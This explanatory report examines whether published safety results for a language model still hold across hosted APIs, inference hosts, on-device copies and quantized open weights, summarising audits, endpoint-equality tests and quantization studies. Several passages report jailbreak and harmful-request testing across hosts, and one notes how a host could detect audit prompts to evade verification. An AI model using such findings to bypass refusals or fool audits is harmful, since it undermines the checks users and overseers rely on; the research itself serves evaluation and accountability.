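# Safety reporting for one AI model offered by API, on devices and as open weights

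## What does it mean to offer one model in several ways?

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large file of numbers called *weights*. The developer sets the weights by training the model on text, and a computer with the file and the right software can then answer questions. The developer also decides who gets the file. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet through an API (application programming interface). It can put a copy on a phone or laptop as part of a product. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. Some developers, including Google, do all three with models from related families.

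A developer can offer one model through several *access modes*: a hosted API, an on-device copy, or open weights. Developers test their models for safety and publish results, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request, or whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Each result comes from one set-up. Someone who uses the model through another access mode gets a different set-up, and whether the result still holds for them depends on what changed.

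### One request, from keyboard to log

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to treat a wasp sting. The app that takes the question (the interface) adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the operator wrote and the user normally never sees. It may also add earlier messages, search results, or a list of tools the model can use, such as a web browser. An *input filter*, often a smaller model trained for this job, then screens the request and can block it. If the filter lets the request through, the text goes to the weights.

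The weights are stored in memory at some numerical precision. Using fewer bits for each number, called *quantization*, makes the model smaller and can change its answers. *Inference software* does the arithmetic and produces the answer a fragment of a word at a time. Its settings include how much randomness to allow and how long the model may reason first. An *output filter* checks the answer. The provider then logs the exchange and can compare it with other requests from the same account, so repeated attempts to get bomb-making instructions may lead to a ban.

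Products order these steps differently, and many skip some of them. This sketch also leaves out some places to intervene. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research for policymakers, adds the hardware, the model's internal computations and its written-out reasoning.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to a deployed system into three layers. The model layer covers changes to the weights, including quantization. The system layer covers system prompts, filters, tools and the rules that route a request to one model or another. The surface layer covers differences such as those between a company's chatbot and its API. Safeguards can sit in more than one of these layers. If a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, anyone who copies the weights also gets the refusals, at least until somebody modifies them. The copy doesn't include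 filters that run on the provider's server. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore warns that some businesses running these two open-weight models will have to add safeguards to match those in OpenAI's own API and products.

A *configuration* is the weights plus everything around them that shapes the model's behaviour. The table shows who usually controls each part. The middle column varies the most because each device's maker decides most of what is in it.

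| | Hosted API | On-device product | Downloaded open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Provider and customer write it | Product maker or app developer writes it | Whoever runs the model writes it, or omits it |
| Input and output filters | Provider runs them on its servers | Only those that ship with the product | None, unless the person running the model adds them |
| Weights and precision | Provider chooses | Maker chooses, usually a small or compressed model | Developer publishes a file; users may compress it further |
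| Inference software | Provider's | Maker's | User's choice |
| Who can see the weights | Provider | Maker; a skilled owner may manage to extract them | Anyone |
| Who can change the model | Provider | Maker, by design | Anyone |
| Who can log and monitor use | Provider | Maker, if the product sends data back | Only the person running it |
| Who can update it | Provider, for all users at once | Maker, once the device installs the update | Developer can publish a new version; users may ignore it |
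| Who can withdraw it | Provider | Maker, in part; an offline device keeps its copy | Nobody |

"Nobody" in the last cell is slightly too strong, because sites that host model files can take them down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone who already has a copy can keep it and post it elsewhere.

### The variants, and the idea of degrees

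Each column of the table covers several arrangements, and the hosted column covers the most. In a chat application, the user types and reads, and the provider decides nearly everything else. Through an API, a software company writes the system prompt, chooses the settings and builds the model into its own product. The provider still sees the requests but may know little about what the product is for.

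Many customers reach a model through another company's cloud, such as Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers. Such a company is called an *inference host*. It uses its own inference software and may add its own filters and logs, so the model's developer may see none of the traffic. Some developers also run a restricted tier for vetted users, such as security researchers whose legitimate work would keep triggering the ordinary filters. Those users may have exactly the same weights as the public, with fewer protections.

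A fine-tuning service lets customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. This changes the model's behaviour without giving the customer the weights, and the provider can inspect the training data and refuse the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as a separate level of access, one step more open than an ordinary API. In a private installation, a customer runs a closed model on its own machines under contract. The contract may forbid changes to the model, but whether the developer can notice them depends on what the customer lets it see. The developer's own staff also use the model before offering it to customers, sometimes in versions that are never released.

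The practice of treating release as a matter of degree owes much to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023). Solaiman looked at systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and set out six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open (which includes training data and code). The more open the release, the more easily outsiders can study and audit the system, and the less control its developer has over the risks.

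Solaiman treats who gets access as a separate choice. A developer can open a hosted model to everyone or only to people it has approved, and it can revoke that approval. Approval restricts access much less once people can download the weights, because they can share the file. Delaying the release of the weights can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

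On-device models fit this gradient poorly. A model built into a phone resembles hosted access in what the user can do, since the user reaches it through an app and has no intended way around that app. But it resembles a download in that the weights are on the user's device. A safety argument that relies on the provider monitoring traffic will usually fail for such a model, and one that relies on users being unable to access the weights is only as strong as the device's security.

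A later paper, *Beyond Release* (2025), points out that people wrongly use "release" and "access" interchangeably, since making something available does not give everyone the means, such as hardware, to use it. The larger of OpenAI's two open models fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which few people own, while the smaller one needs only 16 GB, which a good laptop can provide. The largest open models need more hardware still. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that the computing power and skill needed to run and fine-tune these models concentrate the misuse risk among well-resourced actors. Z.AI, which co-wrote that framework, publishes open models itself and so has a stake in the argument, but the hardware requirement is real. It matters less as smaller models improve and as inference hosts rent out the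 large ones.

### When are two offerings the same model?

In the strictest sense, two offerings are the same model only if every number in their weights matches. Anyone can check this for a downloaded file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. Outsiders cannot run this check on a model hosted on someone else's server. If the weights match, any difference in behaviour must come from the rest of the configuration, and an evaluator who knows the system prompt, filters and settings can try to reproduce the difference.

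A looser answer admits weights that someone compressed from the same original. The numbers are no longer identical and neither, strictly, is the model. The two versions may well behave alike, but that is something to measure. (Low precision does not always mean later compression, either. OpenAI carried out the final stages of training on its open models with most of the weights already at about four bits each.)

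In the loosest sense, versions are one model if they share a name, but a shared name is of very little use for safety purposes. Many on-device models are separate networks from the same family as a hosted model, with fewer weights. OpenAI's two open models share the name gpt-oss and are described in one document, but one has 116.8 billion parameters and the other 20.9 billion. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger scored 30.0 on a set of difficult health conversations and the smaller 10.8. On a 2025 mathematics competition, with tools, the smaller scored slightly higher, 98.7% to 97.9%. So no fixed adjustment converts one model's results into the other's, even for plain capability, and there is no reason to expect one for refusals or resistance to attack. According to its document, OpenAI ran its tests for dangerous capabilities on the larger model.

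Google's names are more confusing. The company's hosted models are called Gemini, its open-weight models Gemma, and the model built into Android phones Gemini Nano. Despite its name, the new Gemini Nano 4 is based on Gemma 4, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Another post on the Android Developers Blog (2026) mentions "additional performance optimizations" on top of that base, which could mean compression, further training or both. Google says Gemma 4 comes from the same research and technology as the hosted Gemini 3, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces open Gemma 4 model with Apache 2.0 license* (2026), but this doesn't establish that the two share any weights. Someone looking for safety results relevant to the phone would do better to start with Gemma 4 and then find out what Google changed.

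A product name may also refer to one version of a model in March and another in June, so careful evaluators record which *snapshot*, or fixed version, they tested.

### Capability, propensity and risk

"Safety result" can refer to a capability, a propensity or a risk. A *capability* is something the model can do, such as find a flaw in a piece of software. A *propensity* is something it tends to do, such as attack a system when nobody asked it to, or help a stranger who asks it to attack one. *Risk*, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Researchers increasingly separate capabilities from propensities when they plan tests. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists both the capabilities and the propensities that could undermine human control as things to assess.

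A model's capability depends heavily on its weights, but its measured score also depends on the settings. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard expert questions, OpenAI's larger open model scored 5.2% with low reasoning effort and no tools, and 19.0% with the same weights but high effort and tools. If a hosted service caps the model's reasoning time and a downloader doesn't, the downloader may be using a noticeably more capable system.

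A different system prompt or a modest amount of further training can shift propensity more easily. A refusal rate therefore measures the model's behavior under the instructions and safeguards the tester used.

Risk depends on all of this and on who the users are, what they want, who is watching, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. Tse and colleagues state that a change in the deployment environment can significantly alter a model's risk profile even if its capabilities stay the same. A model that is good at finding software flaws may pose a tolerable risk behind an API with filters and account bans. If its weights are on a public download site, the model has the same ability but none of the provider's safeguards. A smaller model on a phone may also be unmonitored, yet pose little danger because it isn't good at finding flaws. Distinguishing these three cases requires both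 a capability score and a description of the safeguards, because the first two have the same capability and the last two may both lack safeguards.

### Model cards and system cards

Developers publish such results in documents that grew out of a proposal by Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every released model to come with a record of one or two pages in nine sections, including the model's version, its intended and unsuitable uses, the test data and the results. They were mainly concerned about uneven performance. Commercial face-recognition systems had failed on darker-skinned women, and the documentation would not have warned buyers, so the proposed card breaks results down by group. The two worked examples were a detector of smiles in photographs and a detector of toxic comments, both small models built for a single task.

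A model card leaves out whatever surrounds the model. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of image classifiers that predict what is in a picture. One product may use that prediction to flag harmful content and another to recommend posts, but the classifier's card doesn't show how a product uses its predictions. Meta responded with the *system card*, which *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) describes as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how they use data. Meta's pilot card covered the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed.

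Developers of language models adopted both terms, and OpenAI chose between them for gpt-oss based on how people would access the models. It called the document a model card because other people would build the systems around those models and decide how to keep them safe. The developer of a hosted product can describe the whole system, but the description goes out of date as the system changes. Meta acknowledged this problem with its own cards in 2022 and suggested time stamps as a partial remedy.

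## Is the model behind a hosted service the one that was evaluated?

The system that answers requests to a hosted model today may differ from the one the company tested for the system card, though readers of the card will usually assume they are the same. The company may have changed something since the tests, or the reader may be using another host that set the model up differently. In both cases the model's name can stay the same, and the customer sees only the text that comes back.

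### What providers let outsiders check

Abraham and Bucknall asked whether an outsider could trace a published safety evaluation to the system behind an API, a link they call the chain of custody. They call a change *silent* if it materially affects users and the provider doesn't disclose it. They scored nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions worth 37 points in total. They also scored seven inference hosts on four further questions. They used only public documents and ordinary API access.

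One person scored all nine companies. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. When every company got zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result.

The average was 16.4 points, or 44%. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8), though for part of the study Meta offered its API only as a preview or through a waiting list, which left less to inspect. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals:

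| What the company makes public | Companies |
|---|---|
| API model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results as numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Which snapshot each general name currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such in the changelog | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot used in the safety evaluation | 1 of 9, in part |
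| A way for outsiders to match an API response to an evaluation | 0 of 9 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

Most of these companies publish safety results, and six compare one version with another, but outsiders can't connect the results to a particular snapshot. The changelogs don't help much, since they cover launches and prices better than changes to existing models. Only three or four of the nine (the paper gives both numbers) document how an existing version's behavior has changed.

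GPT-5 is a good example because OpenAI documented it thoroughly. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores for several variants, under the names gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers who use the API can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't identify which snapshot produced the scores. An auditor could guess from the date, but even a correct guess wouldn't establish which usage policy applied during the tests, because OpenAI's policies cover the whole service rather than individual snapshots.

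Anthropic is the only company with partial credit in the table. It lets customers request fixed snapshots and, according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest among several internal snapshots, including versions with the safeguards removed. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to look for the worst case, but customers can't assume that it came from the model they are calling.

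Naming the snapshot would still leave customers relying on the provider's word. The API returns whatever model name the provider chooses, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation. The host Replicate comes closest to allowing this check, because it labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash next to the results and call the same version a year later. Customers must still trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, but Replicate can't update the model without either changing the hash or making it false.

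Customers may not be allowed to run their own tests. Six of the nine companies have terms that forbid benchmarking or that restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. The six include Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for transparency. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among the reasons.

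Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score shows a lack of public evidence, not misconduct. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, reports a similar audit of seven developers and six hosts. None of the 13 had a complete chain of custody in its public documents.

### One name, several services

DeepSeek's API has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024, and the name referred to ten documented releases over nineteen months. Two names can also refer to one model. Shao (2026) used deepseek-chat and deepseek-reasoner for a psychology experiment in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*. Shao found that both names returned the same model identifier, deepseek-v4-flash, and the same system fingerprint. They were two modes of that model, so separate safety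 results for the two names may not describe separate models.

The differences multiply when several companies offer the same model. Abraham and Bucknall document four kinds:

- **Retirement dates.** Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later.
- **Filters.** Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. The same GPT-5 model can therefore answer a request on one service that the other blocks.
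- **Precision.** Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, which uses about four bits per number. Groq offers the same model without disclosing the precision.
- **Deprecation notices.** Cohere retired a model called command-r-03-2024 from its own API in September 2025. Bedrock continued to serve it until August 2026, and there was no public notice to explain the mismatch.

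Together was the only one of the seven hosts to publish the precision of its models. Its disclosure is reassuring for gpt-oss, because OpenAI finished training the model at that precision. A Groq customer cannot tell whether the host has altered the weights further. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that hosts also vary a lot in speed and in how much text the model can take in at once, though they charge close to the developer's price for popular open models.

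The ICML paper adds four small experiments on deployed systems. One looked at responses that steer the user away from a dangerous topic without refusing, which a simple count of refusals could miss. Another compared DeepSeek V3 across endpoints (an *endpoint* is one host's service for one model). A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated the same requests over 30 days with randomness turned off. Behavior varied in all four, but the experiments can't identify the cause. Different answers from two DeepSeek V3 endpoints could come from the weights, a system prompt, a filter or the inference software, and no public record ties either endpoint to the evaluated version.

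### How large can the differences be?

Inference software is the easiest of these causes to isolate, because researchers can run the same weights on their own machines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models on five popular inference packages, called engines, and on a standard reference implementation. They used the same hardware and 16-bit precision throughout, switched off random sampling and sent one request at a time. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model, scored 78.5% with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the engine Ollama.

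Most of that 16.6-point gap comes from Ollama. The other four engines all scored above 73%. For a larger model, Qwen3 30B, scores on the same test differed by less than 0.1 points across engines. The researchers traced the differences partly to default settings, which an engine's developers can correct, and partly to tiny rounding differences from the shortcuts that make the engines fast. A rounding difference can change one word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), changing only the code that computes attention in a single engine altered the text for 39 to 55% of prompts.

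These percentages look more alarming than they are, because altered text often contains the same answer. The safety result is harder to dismiss, though it covers only one small model. Pape and colleagues found that the 7B reasoning model's vulnerability to a standard set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) varied by 8.9 points depending on the engine, with the same weights and prompts.

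Commercial endpoints for the same model also differ. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) tested 19 endpoints for gpt-oss-120b and found overall quality scores between 73.8 and 78.6 out of 100. The paper's details need some caution because it gives the largest gap on one mathematics competition as both 9.5 and 12.5 points.

The most striking safety difference comes from a much less formal source, the LessWrong forum post *the name is not the model*. In June 2026 its author sent the same 100 harmful requests, with identical settings, to the preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro through Google's own API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. The two sets were sent at the same time. A panel of eleven AI models judged 57% of the answers through OpenRouter harmful, against 12% of those from Google.

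The percentages are useful for comparing the two routes, but neither describes ordinary use, because the system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible and labelled the conversation as training data. A simpler count relied on a tag in which the model stated whether it had accepted the request. By that count, the model accepted 51 requests through OpenRouter that it refused through Google, and none the other way round. This exaggerates the gap, because the count missed some of Google's answers, which lacked the tag. Almost all of the differences were on requests of moderate severity, such as fraud and hacking. Through both routes, the model refused nearly all requests about explosives and weapons of mass harm.

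The author then had OpenRouter use two specific routes to Google. Both returned the same dated version string, but a sizeable gap remained. The acceptance rate for that version through OpenRouter also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days.

This is one author's test of one model, and individual outcomes were noisy, with 36 of the 100 decisions flipping between the first two runs. The author can't tell whether the routes used different weights, a hidden system prompt or something else, and relied on OpenRouter to identify which route was which. The post suggests that gaps of this size are possible and that a version string isn't enough to rule one out, but it doesn't show that they are common.

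### How outsiders test an endpoint

If a model's weights are public, an outsider can run the model and compare its answers with those from a host. The comparison has to allow for harmless variation, so matching answers word for word doesn't work. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 questions to several hosts of two open models with random sampling switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies.

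Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a statistical comparison of two samples. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from the reference weights and several from the API. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same character. If *k* is that count, the distance between the two sources is

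$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(r,r')] + \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(r,a)]$$

where *r* and *r′* are answers from the reference, *a* and *a′* are answers from the API, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such pairs. (MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.) Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, and so do two API answers, but a reference answer and an API answer match at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the API ran the same model in the same way, mixed pairs would match as often as the others and the distance would be close to zero.

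Chance alone will push the distance a little above or below zero. To find out how far, the tester compares reference answers with other reference answers many times. If the API's distance is larger than nearly all of the distances from these comparisons, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). The alterations included compressing the weights and adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

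Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted a match with either the full-precision weights or the 16-bit version, but 11 endpoints still failed, including all four from Perplexity and three from Amazon Bedrock. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. All the endpoints from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang is a co-founder of Together and say that no host saw the results before publication.

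A failed test doesn't show what the host did. The host could have compressed the weights or made a mistake with the settings, and either might be harmless. On a set of coding problems, endpoints with larger distances tended to have larger differences in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate (R² = 0.39).

A host can also pass the test without always serving the original model. It can save money by sending only some requests to a cheaper one. When Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a compressed model into those from the original, the test lost nearly all its power when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed model. For smaller models, it usually missed the compression even when every answer came from the compressed version, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier simulations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that whether compression can be detected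 depends on the model and the test prompts. A dishonest host could also learn to recognise unusual test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out.

A strict two-sample test can also flag honest hosts, because they choose their own default settings, such as penalties for repeating words, and often don't document them. In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies recalibrated an adapted version of the test to tolerate this ordinary variation. With 200 requests, the recalibrated test never detected a host that answered 10% of them with another model.

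The company's own method scores how surprising each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. It then adjusts for any shift across the whole batch, since a change of settings tends to move all the scores together, and counts the answers that still look unusual. The method raised false alarms at most 7% of the time on 26 endpoints that the researchers believed were serving the claimed model. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings. In one of the other three trials, where the substitute was the developer's previous model of the same size, it never detected the substitution.

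This approach is more useful to a customer checking whether a host bills honestly than to a safety evaluator, because it is designed to allow some changes that matter for safety. For instance, it treats a default system prompt as normal variation, so an endpoint could pass and still have a different refusal rate from the model described in the developer's model card.

Closed models are harder to test because outsiders have no reference weights. They can compare an API's answers with its earlier ones, which may reveal a change, or compare an unofficial seller with the developer's API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made the second comparison for three "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models. One of them sold access to GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, but the answers differed measurably from OpenAI's on both a mathematics test and a science test. According to the paper, passing such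 a comparison doesn't prove that a seller provides the model it advertises. Comparing a seller with the developer's API also can't show whether the developer still serves the model it evaluated.

Better checks need the provider's cooperation. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each word. These reveal a change of weights more reliably than the text does, but many providers don't offer them, and the values vary a little with hardware and software. A stronger option is a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can produce evidence of which code and weights it is running. In a trial by Cai and colleagues, it reduced throughput by under 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request. The slowdown looks manageable for a busy service, but hosts have to choose to adopt the technology, and the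 evidence would also have to cover the system prompt and the filters.

### The providers' case

Providers can fairly reply that most of this variation is small. In the 2024 audit, 20 of the 31 Llama endpoints passed. Pape and colleagues found that changing the engine left the models' ranking unchanged in 19 of 20 comparisons, and the exception involved two models with nearly equal scores. Cai and colleagues found that compressing a model to 8 bits usually changed its benchmark scores very little. Llama 3 70B, for example, went from 78.2% to 77.8% on a broad test of knowledge.

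Providers also document some of the variation. Microsoft describes Azure's default filters, and Google and Anthropic warn developers that general model names will switch to newer versions. At least five of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's study let customers who need stability request a fixed snapshot. There are also good reasons to allow quick changes. A provider that discovers a new jailbreak should be able to tighten its filter the same day, and few customers would want it to repeat every safety test first. Abraham and Bucknall accept that not every change needs a full re-evaluation, and propose different duties for different kinds of change.

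This is a good defence of using hosted models for mathematics or coding, where most of the measurements come from. Far fewer studies compare refusals or resistance to jailbreaks across hosts, and the two that give figures, from Pape and colleagues and the LessWrong post, found larger gaps than are usual for capability. Hosts whose mathematics scores differ little on average could still differ widely in what the model will help with.

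Documentation also doesn't always include the information customers need. An Azure customer can read that the filters are on and can read OpenAI's safety scores for GPT-5, but those scores don't cover the model and filters together. The customer can reasonably expect Azure to block more harmful requests than OpenAI's API does. It would take a separate test to measure how many more it blocks, and how many harmless requests it blocks as well.

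## Does a safety result still hold when the model is shrunk to run on a device?

Phones and laptops have much less memory than the servers behind a hosted API, so people usually compress a model before running it on these devices. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that a third party often makes the compressed copy, with a single command. Whoever makes the copy may check that it is about as capable as the original, but people usually assume without checking that it refuses the same requests.

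### How quantization works

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each. At that size, eight billion weights take up 16 GB, which is more than most phones have available. At 4 bits each, they take up 4 GB.

Quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and rounds every weight in a block to a multiple of one step size. A 4-bit number has sixteen possible values, and a simple symmetric scheme uses the fifteen whole numbers from −7 to 7. If the largest weight in a block is 0.70, the step is

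$$s = \frac{0.70}{7} = 0.10$$

and the software stores each weight *w* as the whole number nearest to *w*/*s*. It stores 0.23 as 2, which the model later reads as 0.20, and it stores 0.26 as 3, which becomes 0.30. No rounding error in this block can be larger than half a step, or 0.05. The file also has to hold the step size for every block, so real 4-bit formats are slightly bigger than the name suggests. Kaya's main one averages 4.5 bits per weight.

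One unusually large weight makes the rounding coarser for its whole block. If the largest weight were 1.40, the step would be 0.20, and 0.23 and 0.26 would both become 0.20. The number of bits matters even more. In the original block, the step would be about 0.006 at 8 bits but 0.70 at 2 bits, which would round both weights to zero.

Most of the studies below use GGUF, AWQ or GPTQ. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Its labels, such as Q4_K_M or Q2_K, show roughly how many bits each weight uses, though a file usually keeps some weights at higher precision. AWQ and GPTQ are methods for choosing the rounded values. They run sample text through the model to find which rounding errors matter most, a step called calibration.

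### Why refusals can change when ability doesn't

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on the first few words of its reply. Suppose a model gives a 51% chance to an opening like "I can't" and 49% to "Sure", and always picks the likelier one, so it refuses. If rounding errors from shrinking the model lower the log-odds of refusing by 0.1, the chance of "I can't" drops to 48.5% and the model complies. If the model gives the right answer to a factual question a 95% chance, the same shift lowers that to 94.5% and the answer stays the same. A test of general knowledge may therefore show almost no difference, while requests near the boundary between refusing and complying get different answers.

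These changes can run in opposite directions and cancel out. Kaya gave three small models harmful requests with the first eight tokens (word fragments) of a compliant reply already written, and compared the 16-bit originals with 8-bit copies. An AI judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10% of the requests, depending on the model, but the overall rate of harmful answers moved by only about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. A tester who counts changed answers will find a problem in almost any compressed model, so it makes more sense to compare the overall rates on the same requests.

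Rounding also affects some texts much more than others. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The methods tended to make their largest errors on the same web texts, with an average correlation of 0.82. A compressed model can score well on average and still handle a group of inputs badly.

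### When quality holds and refusals fall

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether good quality scores justify skipping the safety tests on a compressed model. The study covers six models from four families, the largest with about 7 billion weights. It includes GGUF versions at up to seven levels of precision, plus eleven 4-bit versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Of the 51 combinations of model and format, Kadadekar used six as baselines, one for each model, and compared the other 45 with them.

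The quality scores measured how coherent the answers were and how closely they resembled reference texts. The safety tests covered refusals of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias. Kadadekar calls a combination a *hidden danger* if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine combinations met this definition, and a tenth missed it because its quality score fell by 2.1 points.

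| Format | Versions compared | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusals (points, AI judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF, Q4_K_M to Q8_0 | 22 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus the near miss | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The study counts refusals in more than one way, so the AI judge's figures in the last column don't exactly match the drops in refusals used to define a hidden danger. By the defining count, the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B refused 68 points less often than the original, while its main quality score rose by 8 points. Compression is unlikely to improve a model that much, so the score probably isn't a very good measure of quality. This doesn't weaken Kadadekar's argument, which is about developers who rely on such scores.

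Kadadekar also had a second AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 of the answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and all ten combinations stayed in the same category. But no human checked the labels, and the tests used only single-turn English requests.

Direct safety tests take time, so Kadadekar proposes an index for deciding which versions need them most. It measures how much the wording of a model's refusals changes after compression, for example in their length and whether they still begin with the same stock phrase. With a cutoff of 0.10, the index flagged all ten worrying combinations and put 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group.

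The index's perfect score on ten cases is less impressive than it sounds, because Kadadekar chose the features and the cutoff using the same 45 versions. The result held when Kadadekar left out one version at a time and recalculated the weights, but this doesn't test the choice of features. With only ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate also goes down to 72%. Kadadekar says anyone using the index on other models should recalibrate it first. They would also have to collect refusals from each compressed model, which is already a good part of a safety test.

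### Studies that found little or no loss

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, and had a panel of six AI models judge about 322,000 responses. At 4 bits, the success rate of attacks stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. They consider temperature, the setting that controls randomness, a larger risk than compression, because vulnerable models often gave different decisions on the same request at high temperatures.

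Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, found that the answer depends on how the method and the model combine. They tested two models on 1,067 difficult questions. An AI judge, which agreed with human raters 92% of the time, found these shares of safe answers:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
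| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit, QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves some of the most important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. A developer who tested only Llama would have picked the wrong method for Mistral.

Five linguists also rated Llama's answers. They judged 90.6% of them safe at 16 bits and 90.8% with QUIK at 4 bits, so they detected no loss of safety. With QUIP# at 2 bits, the safe share fell to 78.8%. The drop came partly from unsafe answers and partly from gibberish or repeated text, which rose from 0.7% to 6.3%.

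### Why the studies disagree

The number of bits explains part of the disagreement. Across these studies, 8-bit copies usually behave much like the originals, and 2-bit copies are often worse. The studies disagree mostly about 4-bit copies, even when they use the same method. Kadadekar found hidden dangers in three of five AWQ versions, while Prasad and Pal used AWQ for all their 4-bit models and mostly found no harm.

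Results can differ even for the same model. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 23 points less often than the original. Kaya made another AWQ version with different software, and its compliance with jailbreaks changed by only one point. The studies used different prompts, which could explain some of the gap, but Kaya's experiments suggest that the model files may also differ.

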